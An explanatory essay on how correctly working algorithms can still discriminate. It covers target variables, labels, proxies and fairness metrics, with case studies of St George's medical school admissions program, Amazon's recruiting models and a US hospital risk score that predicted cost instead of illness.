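# Why a correctly working algorithm can still be unethical, and how the way it is built can make it discriminate

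## What it means for a program to work correctly and to discriminate

An algorithm is a finite series of precise instructions for turning an input into an output, and a computer program is an algorithm written in a form that a machine can run. Many of the programs that banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use to sort people contain a model, which is a formula that turns facts about a person into a score, such as the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Programmers rarely write this formula by hand. In machine learning, they supply a large set of past cases, and a training program searches for the formula whose outputs come closest to what happened in those cases.

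Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an algorithm unjustly or unlawfully disadvantages people of a particular race, sex, age or other group. Sometimes a bug causes it. The harder cases involve bug-free programs that do what their makers asked and pass their tests, but still leave one group worse off in a way that many people find wrong.

A specification is the written or implied statement of what a program should do. A program works correctly if it meets its specification, including any required level of accuracy. The people whom the program sorts usually had no part in setting those requirements.

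### Three questions about one program

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, a page about the agency's independent checks on software, sums up verification as “Are we building the product right?” and validation as “Are we building the right product?” Verification compares a program with its requirements, and validation compares it with the needs of the mission and the customer. Neither checks whether the customer pursues those needs in an acceptable way, which is what most disputes about discrimination concern.

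Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Its specification requires a program that predicts which applicants will miss three payments within two years, and that is right at least 85% of the time on past borrowers whose records weren't used in training. An engineer runs the test and finds that 87% of the predictions are right, so the program is verified. The result also partly validates the program, because it shows that the predictions hold for borrowers outside the training set. But the test leaves out everyone the lender turned down in earlier years, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. It also can't show whether missed payments were a sensible thing to predict.

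The records can also be wrong. Barocas (2019) points out in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that training data serve as the ground truth, so a model trained on tainted examples looks good under standard evaluation. If past managers marked women down and the model does the same, its low ratings count as correct predictions.

A decision based on perfect records can still be unacceptable. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* separates the ethics of an action from the quality of the evidence behind it, and says an action can be discriminatory solely through its effect on a protected group, even if the prediction was well founded. Most law is less strict, since courts usually let a decision-maker justify an unequal effect. Still, the separation seems right, because an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether acting on it is acceptable.

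Even on the decision-maker's own terms, "correct" must be defined carefully. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three decisions about the same person. For example, suppose a school wants to fail students who cheated, where y = 1 if a student cheated and y = 0 if she did not.

- The normatively correct decision is to fail her exactly when y = 1. The school can't observe y.
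- The epistemically correct decision relies on features x, such as her submitted answers. It is to fail her when p(x), the true probability of cheating given those features, exceeds a threshold τ that the school has chosen.
- The actual decision relies on a model's estimate of that probability and on the school's records of x, and both may contain mistakes.

If τ is 0.9 and 95% of students who hand in answers like hers have cheated, failing her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she is one of the other 5%. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that both kinds of correctness measure a decision only against the school's own principles. A critic can still say that the threshold permits too many false accusations, or that the school shouldn't punish the conduct at all.

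If the lender had specified that the program must not disadvantage women, a program that did so would be broken. Engineers can test for equal error rates as readily as for accuracy. Incomplete specifications therefore partly explain how a correctly working program can be unethical. But somebody still has to choose which kind of equality to require and between which groups, and they can't settle that by running the program.

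### Where people choose

The standard account of how such choices lead to discrimination comes from Solon Barocas, who studies the social effects of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that the discrimination almost always results unintentionally from how an algorithm is used, rather than from a programmer's conscious choice, and goes through the building of a model step by step to show where it enters. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already given a shorter version to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

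Builders begin with a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. An employer may want to predict who will be a "good" employee, but that is not something a database contains directly. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company choosing whether to define a good worker by high sales or punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often, and choosing punctuality will disadvantage them even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. Barocas and Selbst accept that any definition of "good" is subjective. They conclude that builders have to consider the effect on protected groups from the start, because it may be too late to avoid that effect afterward.

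Labels are the recorded values of the target variable for individual past cases, and they are often somebody's opinion. If an employer has consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model that learns from those decisions will turn them away too. If supervisors rated disabled workers lower than their performance deserved, a model trained on those ratings will likewise underrate them, because it has no other information about how well they worked.

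The builders also decide whose cases to collect. Boston used an app called Street Bump, which gathered data on road conditions from volunteer drivers' phones. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it to show how a sample can be biased without anyone being prejudiced. If fewer poor people own smartphones, potholes in poor districts go unreported and the city repairs fewer of them. Boston set out to correct for this. Barocas and Selbst give a hiring example in which a firm has few older employees. If the older employees who excel have different credentials from the younger ones who excel, the model will mostly learn the credentials of the younger ones, because there are more of them.

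The builders then select input features, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. A short list that describes most people well can describe a minority badly. For example, employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may be a poor measure of skill at the job, and members of some protected groups attend famous universities at lower rates. More detailed information would reveal the able applicants in these groups, but it costs money, so Barocas and Selbst ask whether the extra expense can justify assessing some groups less accurately than others.

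Training also needs an objective, which is the number that the training program makes as small or as large as it can. A common one is the total number of mistakes, in which a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 past borrowers belong to one group and 50 to another. A model that errs on 4% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller makes 38 + 15 = 53 mistakes. Another model errs on 6% and 10%, and makes 57 + 5 = 62. A training program told to minimise mistakes will return the model with 53, and it will have worked correctly. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues against the assumption that values affect machine learning only through the data and the decisions at the end. The choice of objective seems to be a clear example of another way values affect it.

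A model's score leads to action only after somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a person. In 2011 Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson used thresholds to argue that some algorithms cannot be designed without a value judgment. They call an algorithm essentially value-laden if, everything else being equal, designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently. An algorithm that sorts words alphabetically is not essentially value-laden, because it has one right output whatever the designer's values.

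Their main example is software that estimates the volume of blood in a heart from a magnetic resonance scan. Blood appears as lighter grey and muscle as darker grey, with a blurred border between them. The program labels every pixel above some lightness T as blood, so a higher T gives a smaller volume. Because the scan is noisy, no principle of physics fixes the right T, and in borderline patients the diagnosis can depend on it. Depending on the setting, the software leans towards false positives (reporting a disease that isn't there) or false negatives (missing one that is).

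Elementary decision theory shows how the threshold for raising an alarm depends on a value judgment. Let p be the probability of disease, m the harm of missing it and f the harm of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is better when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, or equivalently when p is greater than f / (f + m). Someone who thinks a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 0.1, and someone who thinks they are equally bad should set it at 0.5. Medical researchers can describe the consequences of each mistake, but deciding how bad one is relative to the other is a value judgment.

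Kraemer and colleagues recommend letting users set T wherever possible and disclosing the choice wherever it is not. A doctor treating one patient may prefer false alarms, while a scientist gathering statistics may prefer to avoid them. Letting the doctor adjust T moves the judgment from the engineer to the doctor, so it does not make the program neutral, as an engineer might claim. Kraemer and colleagues also worry that programmers reuse components whose formal specifications typically leave out the ethical position behind the threshold. The same component can therefore meet its specification in two different systems while tending towards opposite errors.

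The harm a program does also depends on how people use its output. A lender can respond to a high risk score by refusing the loan, charging a higher interest rate or calling early about a repayment plan, and a wrong score does much more harm in some of these cases than in others. Having a person make the final decision helps less than one would hope, because people tend to follow a computer's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. The way a model is used can also change the data that the next one is trained on. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime. They record more crime there, the figures appear to justify more patrols, and the extra patrols record still more crime.

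Friedman and Nissenbaum had proposed another division in 1996, based on the origin of the bias instead of the stage of the work. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. A model that copies an employer's old prejudice would be an example. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. For example, a screen with room for ten suppliers must list them in some order, and alphabetical order will favour the same firms every day. Emergent bias arises only in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers expected, for example when people who read with difficulty use software designed for fluent readers. The word "emergent" can mislead because Barocas and Selbst apply it to any discrimination that results from the process without anyone intending it. Friedman and Nissenbaum would classify much of what Barocas and Selbst describe as pre-existing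 bias.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In statistics, to discriminate means only to tell things apart, and a credit model that couldn't do this would be useless. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability.

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. The European Court of Human Rights, as quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, looks for a difference in the treatment of people in “analogous, or relevantly similar, situations” that is based on an identifiable characteristic. A program that subtracts points from every woman's application would qualify. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral burdens one group more without adequate justification. This concept is more useful for most of the failures above because it doesn't require an intention to discriminate. European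 Union law excuses such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, though courts vary a good deal in how strictly they apply such tests.

The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, which are close to the European ones but not exact equivalents. Barocas sums up disparate treatment as "formal" and "intentional", and disparate impact as "unjustified" and "avoidable". Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, report that a memo of June 9, 2026 from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate impact claims, on constitutional grounds. A later administration can reverse that position, and the employment statute still contains the provision on disparate impact.

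Legal scholars disagree about whether algorithms make discrimination harder to prove. Barocas and Selbst thought they do, because discrimination that nobody chose can be unusually hard to trace to its source or explain to a court. Kim and Eisler think algorithms make it easier. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently before and after lunch, and nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions to check. A program applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can rerun it with altered inputs. US employment law also requires a claimant to point to a single identifiable practice, and a program is one. The lack of such a practice helped defeat the claims of about 1.5 million people against Walmart in 2011, when the Supreme Court found no common way in which thousands of managers had used their discretion.

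The two views conflict less than they appear to. Kim and Eisler are mostly right about measuring a disparity once someone has access to the program. Even then, it would still be hard to trace the disparity to a step in building the model, as Barocas and Selbst describe. Kim and Eisler also concede that claimants seldom get that access. A person who is refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see how the bank treated other applicants.

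Human decision-makers discriminate too, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that a system that looks bad compared with an ideal world can still look better than the people it replaced. He also points out that a model may sort people into new classes that don't correspond to any protected attribute, in which case most discrimination statutes won't apply, however unfair the sorting seems.

### Counting mistakes by group

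Comparing groups requires counting errors, usually with a confusion matrix, a table that divides people by what the model predicted and what happened. In the invented example below, a lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. The model scores each borrower's chance of default as either 60% or 10% and flags everyone with the higher score for refusal.

| | Group A | Group B |
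|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (true positives) | 120 | 300 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positives) | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negatives) | 80 | 50 |
| Not flagged, and repaid (true negatives) | 720 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 200 of 650 = 31% |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 200 of 500 = 40% |
| False positive share | 80 of 1,000 = 8% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |

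The last three rows divide the number of mistaken flags by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Here, those people are the borrowers who repaid, and they are about three times as likely to face refusal in group B as in group A. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. It is 40% in both groups, so by this measure the model treats them alike. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags.

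Writers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check the denominator. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the "false positive rate" as the share of people predicted to have the trait who don't have it, which is the false discovery rate in the table.

The model in the example is also calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Of the people with a score of 60%, 60% defaulted in both groups (120 of 200 in A and 300 of 500 in B). Of those with a score of 10%, 10% defaulted in each group. Without calibration, an official would have to read the same score differently depending on the person's group. But the model still produced the unequal false positive rates in the table. The groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that actually has the outcome, which is 20%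 for A and 35% for B. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all of these measures at once. This conflict is central to the dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending.

A simpler method ignores errors and compares the share of each group that gets the good result. Here the lender would accept 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison resembles disparate impact, although in law unequal shares only begin the argument over whether the practice is justified.

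### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

A model can still discriminate after race or sex is removed from its data, because other data can be correlated with them. Suppose that a city has two groups of equal size and two districts, X and Y. 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in X, and everyone else lives in Y. A lender that sees only people's districts lends to everyone in X and no one in Y. It therefore accepts 80% of group A but only 20% of group B.

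This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. If 95% of past borrowers in X and 88% of those in Y repaid, and the lender accepts applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, then judging applicants by district means accepting those from X and rejecting those from Y. The district acts as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another by design or by accident. The lender uses it to stand in for creditworthiness, but it also happens to stand in for group membership, since guessing a resident's group from the district alone would be right four times out of five. The rule treats all residents of X alike, so a charge of direct discrimination would be hard to sustain. A charge of indirect discrimination would depend on whether the lender could justify sorting people by district.

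Computer scientists call this a redundant encoding because other data still contain the deleted information. Some encodings are much harder to notice than a postcode. In 2009 researchers showed they could predict a male Facebook user's sexual orientation from the share of his friends who identified as gay men.

Ordinary records may hold less information about people's group membership than the theory suggests. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of health care data, found that once a model had people's names and locations, further electronic health information added little about their race or ethnicity, and the estimates stayed noisy. This offers some reassurance about medical records, but not about the lender, whose only input is location.

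Deleting the attribute also makes the harm harder to see, because without a record of who belongs to which group, the lender cannot calculate the 80% and 20% figures. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone writes that a decision-maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the model learns from them, instead of blocking the attribute or using it unchanged.

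Deleting the proxies as well often removes information that the decision-maker has a fair reason to want. Barocas and Selbst separate models that discriminate because they are "not good enough", through bad labels or thin samples, from models that are "too good" and accurately reproduce an unequal world. Better data can help with bad labels and thin samples, but a model that is already accurate has no such flaws to fix. Their example is Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. It found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because neighbourhoods in the United States are segregated by race. Other companies with the same purpose kept it.

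## A medical school's admissions program that copied its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with an early example of a program whose correctness was measured against people's opinions. Before the program, staff read the written applications and chose about a quarter of the applicants to interview. Roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so most rejections came before the interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the readers, thought a computer could take over this slow work, and he began writing a program in the 1970s. He also hoped to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies between readers.

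Franglen studied how he and his colleagues sorted applications and wrote rules to imitate them, without using machine learning. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how he modified the program until its results came close to the selection panel's. In 1979 the panel and the program both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed in 90 to 95% of cases. The school's administrators concluded that the program could replace the readers, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

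The program met its implied specification, which was to grade applicants as the panel would. But the test compared the program only with the panel, not with anything the panel was trying to judge, such as who would become a good doctor. The agreement figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the panel turned down three quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with it 75% of the time.

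Franglen's hope of improving on the readers by copying them had some support in psychology. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out conditions under which a mathematical model of a clinician's judgments predicts better than the clinician. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that such models had outperformed human judges. To see how a copy can beat the original, suppose that a reader's score for an applicant is

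score = a × grades + b × reference + e,

where a and b are the weights that the reader usually gives to each item, and e is the variation that comes from tiredness or mood. A model estimates a and b and drops e. If the weights are sensible, its scores are better than the reader's. But if the reader also regularly takes off c points for a foreign name, c is as much a part of the pattern as a and b, and the model keeps it. Goldberg and Dawes were also concerned with how well models predicted real outcomes, which the test at St George's left out.

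### Fifteen points for a name

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and classed everyone as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain, later found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score. Women lost three points on average.

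Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls asking an administrator, William Evans, in November 1986 to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian (Collier 2020). The score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, it rose to 37. Low scores were better, and Evans said that the school would interview the applicant with 19 and reject the one with 37. The 18-point difference matches the amounts in IEEE Spectrum, 15 for the name and 3 for being a woman, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points taken off, as if high scores were better.

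Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives the same number for non-Caucasian applicants alone. The sources also disagree about the total number of applicants. The editorial gives both 2,000 and about 12 for each of 150 places, or 1,800, while IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500. Sixty people are therefore between 2.4% and 3.3% of all applicants. With 2,000 applicants, the school held only about 500 interviews, so 60 is 12% of the interview places. If 70% of these people had gone on to receive an offer, as other interviewees did, the scoring deprived about 42 people a year of a place at medical school.

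The same figures show that the 1979 test could reveal little about bias. If the panel's bias denied 60 people an interview, and the school kept the number of interviews fixed, 60 others took their places. An unbiased program that otherwise copied the panel perfectly would then have differed from it on 120 of 2,000 decisions, and so agreed with it 94% of the time. That is within the range Franglen reported, and a program could have exceeded 94% only by copying some of the bias.

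### The warnings and the inquiry

Collier writes that Evans had raised the discrimination internally in 1984, before Collier discovered it himself. He quotes a confidential memo in which Evans's manager wanted the matter kept quiet in case Collier heard of it. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Collier also mentions a review, by a senior committee, but says that it took place before the school formally adopted the program and that the committee saw nothing wrong.

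Younge reports that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element, and that nobody had raised this when staff reviewed it. The memo Collier quotes is hard to reconcile with that defence, though Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote 34 years later. The rules matched the panel because they came from past admissions, and Franglen offered that origin as a reason not to worry about them.

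Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer, wrote to the Commission the day after the discovery. Lowry and Macpherson date the complaint to December 1986. The Commission published its report on February 25, 1988, and found the school guilty of discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice under the Race Relations Act. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three of them. If the program turned away 60 people in each of its four years of full use, it turned away 240 in total.

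Many staff did not know what the program contained, and the Commission criticised those who knew and failed to report it. It recommended that everyone who uses a program for selection should find out what is in it, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about racial origin, because otherwise nobody could compare the applicants with the students a school accepted. National admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

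Both men suffered for making the complaint. Collier recalls that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had lost any chance of a professorship, though he later became a professor. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, writes that Burke never became a professor.

### A school with more minority students than most

St George's had a better record of admitting ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. Burke and Collier had compared 11 of the schools, using the names and, where possible, photographs of students who took their final examinations from 1982 to 1984. Gulliver reports that 12% of the students at St George's came from ethnic minorities, against 14% at the Royal Free, the highest figure, and 6% at Guy's and St Thomas's. Lowry and Macpherson cite 5% at Westminster and call the comparison “more worrying than reassuring” because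 of what it suggested about the other schools.

The 12% is weak evidence about the program, however, because a medical degree takes about five years and most of these students would have started by 1979, when people still did the screening. Younge gives another reason why the problem was hard to see from the intake in later years. 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Many of them had earned the grades and got in by a route that didn't depend on the first screening.

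The share of a medical school's entrants who are female or from a minority is weak evidence of whether the school discriminates. McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, criticised claims of discrimination from the mid-1980s that were based on these shares, because they assumed that female and minority candidates made up similar proportions of applicants at every school. A school that attracts many minority applicants can reject some of them unfairly and still admit more of them than other schools do.

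### Did the program add any bias?

Lowry and Macpherson thought it important that Franglen's program had added no bias and was “merely reflecting that already in the system”. A review on the legal website Jotwell calls this remark alarming. The remark fits what Franglen told his colleagues about where the penalties came from, but the 1979 test can't establish that the program added no bias. The program and the panel differed on 5 to 10% of cases, or 100 to 200 of 2,000 applicants, and that figure doesn't show whether the differences mainly involved minority applicants.

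A program that copied the selectors' average bias exactly could still reject more or fewer minority applicants than they did, depending on how many were close to the cutoff. If one of three readers takes 45 points off for a foreign name and the other two take off nothing, the average penalty is 15 points, and the program applies it to every applicant with a foreign name. If 30 of these applicants would each clear the cutoff by 10 points without a penalty, and the school divides them equally among the readers, the hostile reader rejects 10 and the others accept 20. The program rejects all 30. If the applicants would each clear the cutoff by 30 points, the hostile reader still rejects 10, but the program rejects none.

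The program also preserved the selectors' habits from the 1970s. Selectors retire or change their minds, but the program's rules would have stayed the same until somebody rewrote them. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff regarded the program as beyond question, and Collier says the dean told him he wouldn't understand it. The harm was limited to one school, and rejected applicants could hope for an offer from another. Today, one supplier's algorithms can affect applicants at many employers. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used algorithms from one firm, HireVue, as of May 2023.

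### Why the code was proof

Collier's experiment with Evans was a simple paired audit, a test that submits cases identical except for a sign of group membership and compares the decisions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues, as Kim and Eisler do, that the chance to run such tests is a great advantage of algorithms, because people may lie about their reasons or not know them.

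Proving discrimination by human selectors took far more work. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjustment for qualifications and some other factors, minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). The best evidence that this gap didn't come from an unmeasured difference between the groups, such as motivation, was that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Differences in motivation should follow ethnic origin rather than surname, and should count against applicants at every school, but minority applicants did significantly worse at only 12. Selectors at those schools were probably reacting to names, much as the program had. McManus later wrote that the case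 against St George's was “readily proven” because the selection process was in the code.

Still, the code had been in full use for about four years before anyone outside the school learned what it did, and access to it had depended on an open office door. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep their algorithms and training data for inspection.

### Amazon's recruiting models

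Franglen's program contained an explicit penalty, but machine learning can produce one that nobody wrote, as Amazon discovered when it tried to automate part of its recruitment. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project. According to the report, a team began work in 2014 on a tool that rated candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which recognised about 50,000 terms, and trained them on résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

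The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges and to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

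A shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself explain the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and the company had hired 10% of each. Penalising the word "women's" wouldn't help a model predict who was hired, because applicants who used it did as well as everyone else. If the company had hired only 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection, and penalising it would make the model more accurate. A model that scored résumés by their similarity to those of past recruits could penalise the word even with equal hiring rates, since 90 of the 100 recruits would be men. Dastin doesn't specify which kind of model Amazon used. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes something like the similarity model in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, where she writes that a tool of this kind is virtually guaranteed to reproduce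 the existing workforce.

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. At St George's, an investigator could point to the rule about names. If each of Amazon's models had one weight per term, the team had 25 million weights to check, and few people would think to check the weights for "executed".

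Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Franglen's program, which passed its test, stayed in use until Collier and Burke complained.

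## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A builder can avoid copying selectors' prejudices by training a model on a measured outcome instead of people's decisions. Many American hospitals use scores that predict how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. Anyone with the insurance records can later check these predictions against the actual cost. But the hospitals use the scores to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, and spending can be a poor guide to how sick a patient is.

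Hospitals give patients with high risk scores places in care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. To identify these patients directly, hospitals would have to estimate how each one would fare with and without the programme, which is difficult. They instead assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

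*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these scores. The paper doesn't name it, but New York's regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the score's inputs, target variable and predictions, and could link these to the patients' later health records.

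The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients received a new score every year, so the sample contains about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them from Black patients. The hospital automatically identified everyone who scored above the 97th percentile as a candidate for its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

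The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. The developer had specifically excluded race.

### Accurate about cost and wrong about illness

The score was correctly calibrated for cost, its target variable, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with 26.3% more active chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic enrolment.

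| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A count of conditions could mislead because it includes only those a doctor has recorded, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

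Sicker people generally cost more, but cost understated how much care Black patients needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses.

Accurate predictions of cost understate Black patients' needs when less is spent on them than on White patients with the same conditions. Suppose a White patient with H chronic conditions costs aH dollars a year, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs aH − d. If a White patient and a Black patient each cost C dollars, the White patient has C/a conditions and the Black patient has (C + d)/a, so the Black patient is sicker by d/a conditions. If each condition adds $3,000 and d is $1,800, the difference is 0.6 conditions. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give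 these two patients the same score, so making the model more accurate about cost would not correct the error.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poor patients can struggle to find transport, time off work or childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many of them got treatment late.

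Comparing group shares, as people did with the student intake at St George's, would have been falsely reassuring. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, well over their 11.9% share of the sample. Across the whole sample, Black patients also cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. They had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, against 1.2 for White patients. A score based on illness would have selected even more Black patients.

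### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would be above the cut-off if the score reflected illness. They compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

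*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the effect of changing the target from cost to illness when it says the hospital would have reached a share of 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. When the researchers changed the target in a separate experiment, they got a smaller figure.

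For that experiment, they trained three models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in their labels, which were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

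| Model's target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models performed similarly by the usual measures, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who compared only predictive performance would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

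The hospital's doctors did little to correct the score. They could enrol lower-ranked patients or pass over higher-ranked ones, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a small correction, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the programme 29.2% Black. Those patients had 7.6% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled.

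The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

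### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had sensible reasons to predict cost. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most seem to offer the most room for savings. Insurers already hold precise records of cost, while no single number measures health. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The society, eight large insurers and two hospitals declined to comment on the findings about race, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

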